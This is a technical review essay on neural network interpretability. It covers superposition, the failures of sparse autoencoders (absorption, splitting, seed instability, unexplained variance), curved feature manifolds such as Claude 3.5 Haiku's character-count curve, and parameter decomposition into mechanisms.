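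A layer can store exponentially many features, but for families of tasks like this one it can compute only about as many as the square of its width. A network could still simulate a much larger one within this limit, but it could not compute as many features as it can store. A particular task may need fewer neurons than a design that has to handle every order.

Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved such a result for one task. A single layer can compute "A and B" for every pair of inputs if no more than a fixed number of inputs are on at once. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it fires when at least two of them are on. The average of the neurons connected to both A and B then shows whether both are on. The theorem guarantees this for a layer whose width grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. For a million inputs that power is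 about 25 billion, so the theorem is not yet a useful guide to networks of realistic size.

Neither proof shows that training finds these solutions. Braun and colleagues seemed to have trained 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, but Bhagat and colleagues later traced the advantage to features that the target mixed together. The advantage was largest when the target mixed them only slightly, although these results came from single runs with no error bars.

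The strongest example in a trained network comes from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained a network on the unmixed task with errors raised to the fourth power. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to that other feature in every pair they tested, which shows that the output depends on the shared code. But training on the same task with squared errors did not produce such a code, and language models use a different loss from either, so the result may not carry over to them.

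The phrase detectors in the Pythia models are perhaps the nearest thing to computation in superposition found in real language models. Recognizing "social security" means combining "the previous word was *social*" with "this word is *security*", and several polysemantic neurons seem to do this together. However, being able to read a combination from the activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues showed that suitable random networks also make all such pairs readable. A stronger test would remove the neurons' joint response to the phrase and check whether the model still treats the phrase as a unit.

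### Was this everyone's default expectation?

Some researchers object that the main prediction was never in doubt. Language models can discuss far more things than they have dimensions, so they must somehow represent more things than dimensions. Few people outside interpretability would have expected each neuron to represent only one thing. On this view, interpretability researchers refuted their own unlikely hypothesis about neurons, then counted what everyone else had assumed as evidence for superposition.

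Defenders reply that superposition also requires features to be sparse and to lie along directions that a search can find, which could have turned out to be false. Even someone who believed in superposition might have expected principal component analysis to find the most meaningful directions, at least for the most important features. In practice, searches that favor sparsity find directions that are easier to interpret than those from principal component analysis.

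The critics answer that directions can be easier to describe without giving a better understanding of the model. There are vastly more latents than principal components, and each latent accounts for only a tiny part of what the model does. People can reproduce almost none of a model's performance from written descriptions of either latents or principal components. People may also find rare, specific things easier to describe than common, diffuse ones. If so, high scores for sparse directions partly reflect how people think.

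The objection is convincing about the number of things represented. If nearly every account of how networks work implies that they represent more things than they have dimensions, confirming this does not favor superposition over the others. The objection is less convincing about sparsity. In the test with Alice's snack, Cunningham and colleagues measured the model's output rather than anyone's ability to describe a direction, and changing a few sparse latents was still more effective than changing the same number of principal components. This is evidence about the model itself, though it comes from one simple task in a small model.

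## Failures of recovered features and what they count against

Much of the evidence that real networks use superposition comes from sparse autoencoders, but their latents often do not behave as a network's own features should. With each failure, researchers have to decide what to blame. From least to most damaging for the theory, the fault could lie with:

- the training method, if the features exist but the autoencoder misses them;
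- the sparsity assumption, if the network does not use the description with the fewest active latents;
- superposition, if layers do not hold more features than dimensions;
- the features claim, if a network has no definite set of features to find.

If superposition protects the features claim from evidence, we would expect the blame to stop at the first two, whatever the failure.

### Splitting and breaking down

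When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their list of latents, one for base64 text was replaced by three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. The larger list could simply be more detailed, since a network may represent both base64 in general and its varieties.

But an autoencoder can also split a feature that has no parts. In a test described by Shi and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues (2025) drew points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features to find. A randomly constructed list of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best list of two, over a wide range of sparsity penalties. Makelov's team also studied a name that could be in one of only two positions, and found that GPT-2 Small's information about the position was split among at least ten latents. These mostly responded to separate small sets of sentences with no obvious theme.

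If longer lists came closer to a network's basic units, they would leave less out, and their entries would not break down into simpler ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested both points in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, mainly on GPT-2 Small. They first added latents from a list of 1,536 to a list of 768. Adding latents without a close counterpart in the shorter list, such as one for the phrase "make sure", tended to improve the reconstruction of the activations, so the shorter list lacked some information.

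They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents in place of activations. It had 2,304 entries, used about four per latent, and explained 55 percent of the variance. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's entries, a language model picked the right latent out of five options 73 percent of the time.

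Leask and colleagues attributed these combined latents to the sparsity penalty, because one latent for "blue square" incurs a smaller penalty than separate latents for "blue" and "square". However, the second autoencoder decomposed the first one's weights, which doesn't show how the language model uses the latents. Related features tend to have similar directions, so even an indivisible Einstein feature might look as if it were partly made of "scientist" and "Germany".

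### Absorption

A latent can also miss obvious cases. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect detector. But it did not respond to the word "short", which the model can spell.

A different latent, for the word "short", supplied the "starts with S" component instead. Its direction contained only a little of that component, but it fired strongly enough to supply about the usual amount. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S, and no other latent had a comparable effect. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component first, switching the latent off no longer mattered.

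This happens because the sparsity penalty is smaller when one latent covers both "short" and "starts with S" than when two separate latents are active, as in the earlier example of two directions and their sum. The autoencoder therefore reduces the penalty by keeping the "starts with S" latent inactive whenever "short" is present.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. Since this example contains no superposition, absorption can't be evidence against superposition. It counts against the assumption that the sparsest description is the one the network uses. Features can be rare, as Elhage and colleagues argued, even if the shortest list of active latents isn't the right one.

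Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. This is a serious problem for the plan to make AI systems safe by listing their features. A latent labeled "deception" might fail to activate on one particular kind of deception, and the examples that activate it most strongly would not reveal the gap.

One repair, the Matryoshka autoencoder, requires the first latents in the list to rebuild the activations on their own, so general latents have to stay general. It does better on a standard measure of absorption. But as Shi and colleagues note, its designers impose the hierarchy of latents in advance, so the autoencoder does not show that the network uses one.

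### Different latents from different seeds

If an autoencoder found the features a network uses, training it twice should give roughly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They paired the latents of the two autoencoders as well as possible, and counted a pair as shared if both its incoming weights and its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of them.

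Two lists of about 33,000 latents each, from the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their latents. After nine runs, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical list still appeared in no other list. Some of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but the latent paired with it in the other list had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10. Any single run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find.

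The result depends partly on the type of autoencoder. Most of these runs used TopK, a newer design that fixes the number of active latents. The older design, which penalizes total activation, gave more stable lists. Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94 percent of latents in lists of 3,072, though by a looser standard.

Paulo and Belrose attributed the differences to a loss with many local optima, solutions that no small change can improve. This explains how the lists can differ, but the loss would have many local optima whether or not the network had definite features. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, offer a more informative explanation. They found that the unstable latents carried little of the information and lay mostly in subspaces that recurred from run to run. The autoencoder may learn different axes for the same subspace in each run.

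### Dark matter

The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 percent of the variance in its activations unexplained. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the unexplained share with the formula

0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. This gives 31 percent for 16,000 latents and 22 percent for a million, and it never falls below 18.6 percent.

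They also tried to predict the error vector, the difference between the activations and the autoencoder's copy, from a linear function of the activations. The prediction accounted for 15 to 72 percent of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. The predictable part shrank as lists grew, so it probably includes features that shorter lists miss. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant in middle layers. A new autoencoder trained on the unpredictable part left 59 percent of it unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the predictable part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. The differences are small, but they suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered features.

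The leftover activity is not just harmless noise. Adding back either part improved the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

To test whether the autoencoder's encoder caused the error, Engels and colleagues chose the active latents with a more powerful algorithm. This reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed the unpredictable part. The unpredictable part may come from dense activity, which would count against the sparsity assumption, or from nonlinear combinations of features, which would count against the claim that features are directions. The autoencoder could also introduce it in some other way.

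### High scores from random networks and directions

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They scored the latents by automatic description, much as OpenAI had scored neurons. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores overlapped with those for the trained network. They fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each word's input with new noise every time the word occurred.

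Latents from a random network probably score well because the network still receives the same input whenever the word "bridge" occurs, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to describe. Latents in later layers became less tied to single words in trained networks, but not in random ones. Heap and colleagues therefore attributed the problem to the scores and recommended measuring how abstract latents are.

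They also suggested that text itself might have a superposed structure that random networks preserve or amplify. If so, superposition would explain the high scores in both trained and untrained networks, but the scores would not be evidence that training produces superposition.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, the latents' directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A third version fixed the weights that determine when latents fire. These restricted versions scored nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders:

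| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behavior | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The 0.8 limit is loose enough for a latent to learn a good deal. A latent at the limit can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Shi and colleagues add that every version kept some trainable parts, and that another test, on a known circuit in GPT-2, clearly separated trained directions from fixed random ones. The near-equal scores are stronger evidence against particular measures than against the latents.

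A second experiment is harder to dismiss because Korznikov and colleagues made the data themselves, and it fitted the superposition hypothesis exactly. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43 percent.

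### Practical tasks

If latents were the features a network uses, they should make good inputs to a classifier, especially when training examples are scarce or unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by comparing classifiers built on latents with logistic regression, a simple linear method, applied directly to the activations. They tried small datasets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. Latents did better on some datasets but worse on average in all four conditions, and combining them with other methods gave no consistent gain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers report being repeatedly "tricked by promising results", which disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

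Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind likewise found that sparse autoencoder latents did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of user prompts. In 2025 the team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders.

These results count more against the autoencoders than against the claim that features are the units of neural networks. A linear probe reads a property along one direction, so its success supports the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis. The tests also assume that a classifier generalizes better if it relies on a few sensible concepts, which may be false even if the latents are perfect.

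Other results are more favorable. Shi and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize professions from data in which gender always predicted profession. A person read descriptions of 67 latents in Pythia-70M that influenced the classifier and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the lowest accuracy for any group rose from 24 to 76 percent. Switching off 55 random latents did not help.

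In a steering test by Wu and colleagues (2025), latents scored an average of 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.894 for simply prompting the model. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that the problem was the automatic labels used to choose the latents. They used human-supervised labels instead, a change that might not have helped. Steering then came close to a standard fine-tuning method, though prompting was still better.

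### Where the blame fell

Most of the explanations blame the autoencoder or the way researchers score it:

| Failure | Possible causes | What researchers blamed | Repair and any new prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Method, features claim | The loss, or the lack of a correct number of features | No repair that settles which splits are real |
| Latents that break down | Sparsity, features claim | The sparsity penalty | Choose the list length to suit the task; no new prediction |
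| Absorption | Method, sparsity | The sparsity penalty | Matryoshka lists; they reduce a known problem |
| Different seeds | Method, superposition, features claim | Many local optima | Compare subspaces; these should recur, and did in one study |
| Dark matter | All four | Missing features, dense activity and autoencoder errors | A better encoder should shrink the error, but mostly did not |
| Random networks | Scores, superposition, features claim | Scores | Measure abstractness; it separates trained from random networks |
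| Near-random directions | Scores, method, superposition, features claim | Scores | Add random baselines; no prediction about networks |
| Weak practical results | All four, or the choice of task | Current autoencoders | Choose latents better; steering improved |

None of these explanations attributes the failures to superposition itself. That is clearly right for absorption, which can occur without superposition, but it is less certain for several other failures. For example, the training method does have many local optima, but that doesn't rule out more damaging explanations.

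Some researchers did count these failures against the features claim. Bricken and colleagues considered that there might be no correct number of features, and Leask and colleagues were unsure whether basic units exist. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a list of latents is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model truly uses. They keep the recommendation to study features but give up, at least for latents, the description of networks that the safety argument needs.

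Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that changing one supposed feature often affects several behaviors, that the effect varies between similar inputs, and that different features can seem to control the same behavior. They want researchers to identify a stable unit, predict what changing it will do, and state what would count as failure, so that failures are harder to blame on something else.

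### "There are more features still to find"

A defender can explain many of these failures by saying that the list of recovered features is too short. A missing concept, a poor classifier or unexplained activity could all come from features that nobody has found yet. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their list was incomplete.

This is sometimes true, as the "make sure" latent shows. It can also be tested. Templeton and colleagues found that the length of list needed to isolate a concept depends on how often the concept occurs, so someone could predict which concepts a longer list will add, then train the list and check. But a defender who names neither the concepts nor the length can use this answer to explain any shortfall. The definition of a feature that relies on a "sufficiently large" network has the same weakness.

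Some existing results limit this defense. Absorption and disagreement between seeds both get worse as lists grow, though they should ease if a shortage of latents caused them. In the artificial data, the autoencoders had enough latents to represent every feature and still missed most of them. The unexplained share of activity in Gemma 2 9B also seems to level off, but this evidence is weaker because the minimum of 18.6 percent is an extrapolation and a different method might do better.

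To rule out too few latents as the reason a dictionary misses a particular concept, researchers would first have to show that the model uses the concept and that the concept is common enough to appear in a dictionary of a given size. They would then have to train several dictionaries of that size, using a method that recovers similar features from artificial data, and find that no latent or small group of latents captures the concept.

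A different finding would weaken the case for superposition itself. Suppose researchers used a method that had proved reliable on known features, and counted only latents that recur across seeds and do not break down into others. If that count stopped growing before it reached the number of dimensions, there would be no sign of more features than dimensions. Nobody has made such a count. Leask and colleagues broke their latents down into 2,304 entries, which is more than the layer's 768 dimensions, but they chose that number of entries in advance.

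### Can a flawed instrument refute the theory?

The best defense of superposition is that a flawed method for recovering features can fail even if the hypothesis is true. Shi and colleagues take this view of most of the failures because those failures concern how researchers estimate features, not how the network arranges them.

I think this is correct, and the artificial data strongly support it. If a method misses most features when superposition is certainly present, its failure to find features in a language model can't show that superposition is absent there.

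But blaming autoencoders for these failures also makes their successes weaker evidence for superposition. If autoencoders can split two features into a thousand latents, finding millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet does not show that it has millions of features. If autoencoders also find interpretable latents in random networks, interpretability does not show that training created the features. Steering tests are more reliable, but they do not test superposition specifically.

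Researchers can test autoencoders most directly on networks trained on board games, because they know the position of every piece independently of the network. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders recovered far more of the board from trained chess models than from random ones, which shows that the method can detect something the models learned in training. Researchers have no such independent record for most of what a language model represents.

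## Revisions of the core claim: manifolds and mechanisms as units

Since 2024, some researchers have revised the claim that features are the units of neural networks, instead of blaming the sparse autoencoder for its failures. Some keep features as the units but allow them to be curves or surfaces as well as straight lines. Others replace features with mechanisms, which are parts of a network's weights that each carry out one step of its computation.

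### Days of the week on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known curved features. The researchers grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions, rebuilt a model's activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2 Small, the days of the week and the months of the year each lay on a circle in calendar order.

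If the days of the week were seven evenly spaced directions in a plane, neighboring days would be about 51 degrees apart. Monday would have an overlap of 0.62 with Tuesday, −0.22 with Wednesday and −0.90 with Thursday. The pentagon described earlier has a similar shape, but it makes no difference which feature is at which corner. The order of the days does matter, because moving two days ahead is the same rotation from any starting day.

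It is unclear how common such shapes are. Engels, Michaud and colleagues inspected about 500 groups of latents from GPT-2 Small and 2,000 from Mistral 7B. Most had no obvious structure, and in Mistral only the groups for days and months clearly did, although two-dimensional plots can hide more complicated shapes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call curved shapes ubiquitous in language models. But they chose concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, age and color, and wrote sentences for Llama 3.1 8B in which little else changed. Their result suggests that continuous concepts often form curves, but not that most features do.

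Anthropic widened its definition of a feature in July 2024 to include these cases. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) summarizes the wider view. An ordinary feature is a ray, a straight line from the origin along which only the feature's strength varies. A feature can also be a manifold (a smooth curve or surface) together with all its smaller and larger copies. On the circle of days, the angle would give the day and the distance from the center would give the feature's strength. Features still add together, and a stronger feature still moves the activations farther from the origin, but a feature no longer has to be a single direction.

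### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Gurnee and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that a language model uses a curve of this kind. They studied how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the limit from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. It has to learn this from tokens, since its input doesn't show the characters laid out on a page.

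When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance. This is more complex than the simplest code, a single direction along which activations move farther as the count rises, although a linear probe still predicts the count well, with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Ten latents were spread along the curve, each responding to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. For most counts, two of them were active, and the ranges grew wider as the counts rose.

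Two experiments tested whether the model uses this curve:

- The researchers set the activations in the curve's subspace to zero in one early layer. This greatly worsened the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break.
- They took a line with 42 characters and changed the count without changing the text. To do so, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

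Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own orthogonal direction would waste dimensions, while a single straight line would make neighboring counts hard to tell apart. A curve that bends through a few dimensions separates them better. As a side effect, the overlap between the representations of two counts falls below zero as the counts move apart, then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues identify this pattern with interference in superposition, so the curved description is compatible with superposition in this case.

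The shape also matters for the next step. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a fixed offset. They then respond strongly when the difference between the two numbers is within a certain range. A list of ten labeled latents would not reveal this rotation.

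But Gurnee and colleagues do not reject the list. They first tried probes and edits without it and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, but say that describing it through latents carries a "complexity tax" of many small pieces and connections. They could replace the pieces with a curve because a character count is a known quantity. This would be harder for a concept nobody can measure.

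They also compare the ten latents to the curve detectors in vision models, whose orientations form a circular variable. The wider definition arguably fits those detectors better than the original, because it treats the whole family as representing one property.

### Does superposition explain the arrangement?

Sharkey lists the arrangement of features among the anomalies that the second wave of interpretability research cannot explain. Jake Mendel had made the case in 2024 with a thought experiment. One person has a perfect list of a layer's features that describes each one and records when it is active. A second person uses the list to build a substitute layer. The superposition hypothesis requires only that the features' directions be nearly orthogonal, so the builder could choose them at random. Mendel argued that this layer would be much less useful to the rest of the network because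 the features would no longer form circles and clusters. Giving the builder the original directions would preserve these structures, but would provide a huge table of numbers rather than an explanation.

Mendel also suggested why sparse autoencoders might work even if directions are not what the network computes with. In any space where similar sentences lie close together, sentences about boats form one cluster and sentences about blue things form another. A method that looks for sparse structure could find both clusters, however the space is organized. Mendel thought a better theory might replace superposition rather than add to it.

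Prieto and colleagues address how features are arranged by dropping the assumption that features occur independently. Interference from unrelated features is noise, but interference from features that tend to occur with the one the network is reading can help. Suppose two words always occur together, and the network stores both along one dimension with a weight of 0.71 each. When both are present, the reading for each word gets 0.5 from its own signal and 0.5 from the other word's, which add up to the correct value of 1.

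This solution also needs smaller weights. The squared weights in the example add up to 1, compared with 2 for two directions of length 1. The squared weights total about 1 per feature in a network that filters out interference, but only about 1 per dimension in a network that relies fully on correlations. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, therefore favors arrangements in which correlated features overlap.

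To test this on realistic data, Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words like "the". Each of the 1.6 million training inputs showed which of these words occurred in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. They trained networks of the 2022 toy-model type to compress and rebuild these inputs. Words with related meanings formed clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

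The months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. January occurs more often near February and December than near August, and analyzing the word records without a network gave the same circle. "December" raised the reading of "Christmas", as it should, while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly canceled out. The network relied even more on context to rebuild "Beatles". It could hardly rebuild the word when it occurred alone, but other words improved the result in 81 percent of the test inputs that contained it. When similar words occurred without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false reading.

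The explanation also implies that the arrangement should disappear when the network has enough dimensions. In an experiment with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it made them orthogonal.

Prieto and colleagues measured the correlations between features in the text, not in the network, so the agreement between the two is a real result. One reader of Mendel's argument had objected that appealing to correlations assumes what it should explain, because a full table of correlations between features contains almost everything about their arrangement. That objection would be a good one if researchers had taken the correlations from the network. However, the result comes from small networks trained to copy lists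 of words, and language models do much more than that.

Correlations do not explain every arrangement, as Prieto and colleagues acknowledge. They trained another network to predict the direction from one American city to another, such as northwest. Each pair of cities occurred only once, so there were no correlations between cities to exploit. A linear probe could still recover the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on, with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing them lowered it to 22 percent. Prieto and colleagues call such features value-coding because they store a quantity required for a calculation.

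The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably a similar case to the city coordinates. A token has only one position in its line, so two counts never occur together. Mendel's objection therefore fails for arrangements that follow from correlations, but not for those that exist because of what the network computes.

### Sparse autoencoders and curved features

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation vector as the sum of one point from each of a few active manifolds, which can be curved. If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to the older picture of features as directions. Superposition occurs when the manifolds together need more dimensions than the layer has. For example, 100 separate circles need two dimensions each, or 200 in total, which is too many for a layer with 150 dimensions.

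They say that they do not claim networks satisfy this model, and that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and partly hope. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* is a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the work took place. It makes a stronger claim, that "we now know" straight lines are not the universal atoms of neural networks.

A sparse autoencoder can represent a curve in several ways. It can use a small fixed group of latents as coordinates for the whole curve, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, or give each part of the curve its own latent, which they call shattering. Dilution falls between the two, with many latents covering overlapping parts. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealized autoencoder captures a shape that needs k dimensions if k of its latents span those dimensions, the reconstruction is accurate enough, and no two latent directions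 overlap by 1/(2k − 1) or more. This limit is 0.33 for a circle in a plane and 0.09 for a curve in six dimensions, so an autoencoder with clusters of similar latents will not meet it.

In Llama 3.1 8B, five types of autoencoder all diluted the curves, using many more latents to rebuild a curve than the curve had dimensions. For calendar years, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, while others fired on years in the same decade.

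According to Bhalla and colleagues, dilution explains several of the failures described in the previous section. Two training runs could cover the same curve with different latents, which fits the finding that unstable latents lie in subspaces that recur from run to run. Changing one latent would push the activations off the curve, so steering would work poorly. A label for one latent would describe only a fragment of a concept. But all these explanations came after the failures, and curves cannot explain every failure, because autoencoders also missed most of the features in artificial data that contained only straight directions.

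### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Latents and curves both describe activations, which are the results of a network's computation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed dividing up the weights that produce those results. They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and write it as a sum of vectors with the same number of entries, called parameter components. One component might contain the knowledge that the sky is blue, spread over neurons in several layers. Removing it should change the output only when the network uses that knowledge.

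Infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the same weights. Braun and colleagues narrow the choice with three requirements:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component involves as little computation as possible.

Components that meet all three requirements are called the network's mechanisms. The requirements are based on the idea that the best account of a network is the shortest complete description of what it does.

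In the earlier pentagon example, the weight matrix W has two rows and five columns, one for each feature. W can be split into five components, each of which keeps one column and sets the other four to zero. The components add up to W, an input with one feature needs only one of them, and each turns a single feature into a single direction. Standard ways of factoring a matrix would find at most two components, because W has only two rows.

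Braun and colleagues look for components without knowing in advance what they are. They estimate how much each one contributes to the output for a given input, run the network with only the largest contributors, and adjust the components until the output matches the original network's. Other terms in the loss keep the components' sum equal to the original weights and penalize components that are more complicated than necessary.

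Braun and colleagues also suggest using this approach to redefine features as "properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms". Under this definition, "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism for exactly that combination. The definition does not require that people can understand the feature or that a larger network would give it its own neuron. Sharkey concludes that mechanisms, not features, are the fundamental units of neural networks, and that computations are more basic than representations.

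Mechanisms would also explain how features are arranged. The latent for Albert Einstein points partly in the same direction as latents for physics, and Braun and colleagues attribute this to physics-related mechanisms that act on everything along that direction.

The new definition is easier to test than the 2022 one because it refers to the network researchers actually have, not a hypothetical "sufficiently large network". But it still depends on what counts as simple, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) admit in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that they have no principled general measure of simplicity. Two reasonable measures could therefore divide the same network into different mechanisms.

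### What parameter decomposition has achieved

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose correct decomposition was known. In a toy model with 40 features and 10 dimensions, the components matched the correct directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, though they were about 6 percent too short. In the network described earlier, with 50 neurons and 100 functions to compute, the method found a component for each function, but some components also computed part of another function. The method required too much computation for real models and was very sensitive to its settings.

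*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept the same aims but used less computation for the search. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the method uses the simplest possible pieces of a weight matrix, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. It also trains a separate function to predict which pieces each input needs.

Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use and an average of 205 were needed at each token. They also made the test of minimality stricter. It should be possible to remove any combination of the pieces that an input does not need, including the combination an adversary chooses to do the most damage. Without this rule, the method could produce a separate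 piece for every training example, which would reveal nothing about the network.

Braun and colleagues argued in 2025 that components could not split as latents do, because components have to add up to fixed weights. The best result comes from Bushnaq and colleagues, who varied the number of available components from half to four times the original number and found that the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that imitate a layer's computation, used more latents whenever more were available. The training method for components is designed to prevent splitting, but its success was not guaranteed.

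Other results are weaker. When the researchers ran the model with only the pieces it supposedly needed, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after 12 percent of its training computation. A short adversarial search changed the model's predictions moderately, with a divergence of 0.83, but a search 16 times as long raised the divergence to 40. Some supposedly unnecessary pieces therefore matter a great deal in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues expect a better search during training to help. They also argue that complete robustness may be unrealistic, since an adversary can exploit random interference in unused parts of a network. That is plausible, but they do not say how much robustness is enough, so it is unclear what would count as failure.

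Some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one for inputs along their read direction and one for inputs in the opposite direction. This is much the same problem as with neuron 4e:55, but in the weights. The researchers added a penalty on frequently used pieces to discourage it.

The researchers also edited the model by hand, changing what one piece writes so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. A standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked a task that suited their approach.

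The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* called its approach, which splits a model's weights into pieces, "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". But *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a rival version, reports that on larger models the pieces are uninterpretable and edits work poorly. Its version ties the pieces to activation space, which brings features back as what the weights read and write.

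### Kept, widened or abandoned

The four tests for a legitimate change give different results for the three proposals:

| Test | Curved features | Arrangement from correlations | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent motivation | Brains and vision models cover continuous variables with overlapping detectors | Words in real text are correlated | Training acts on weights, and an input seems to need only some of them |
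| New testable content | Moving along a curve should change behavior smoothly | Arrangements should follow the data and fade as dimensions are added | Components should stop multiplying, and unneeded ones should be removable |
| Confirmation | Yes, for character counts and several other continuous concepts | Yes, in small autoencoders | The first prediction held in small models, the second only partly |
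| Fit with the program's plan | Yes | Yes | Only with the plan to read weights |

The work on correlations keeps the core claim but revises the superposition hypothesis's assumption that interference is always harmful. It also makes the hypothesis more specific about where feature directions should lie.

Allowing curved features broadens the core claim. Features remain the units, but they need not be directions, so the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is false if many important features are curved. Experiments on real models support this revision, but it could become too permissive. Some smooth curve passes through any finite set of points, so "features are manifolds" excludes nothing unless researchers limit how many dimensions a manifold may need and how many manifolds can be active at once. Bhalla and colleagues include both limits in their model, but a defender who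 relaxed them after each failure would protect the claim without improving it.

Parameter decomposition drops the claim that features are the units but keeps the circuits program's other aim, understanding the weights. In Lakatos's terms, it has a different hard core, so it is a rival program rather than a revision. Sharkey claims only that mechanisms resolve the anomalies "in theory". So far, parameter decomposition has had one clear success, on models much smaller than the one in which Gurnee and colleagues traced how characters are counted.
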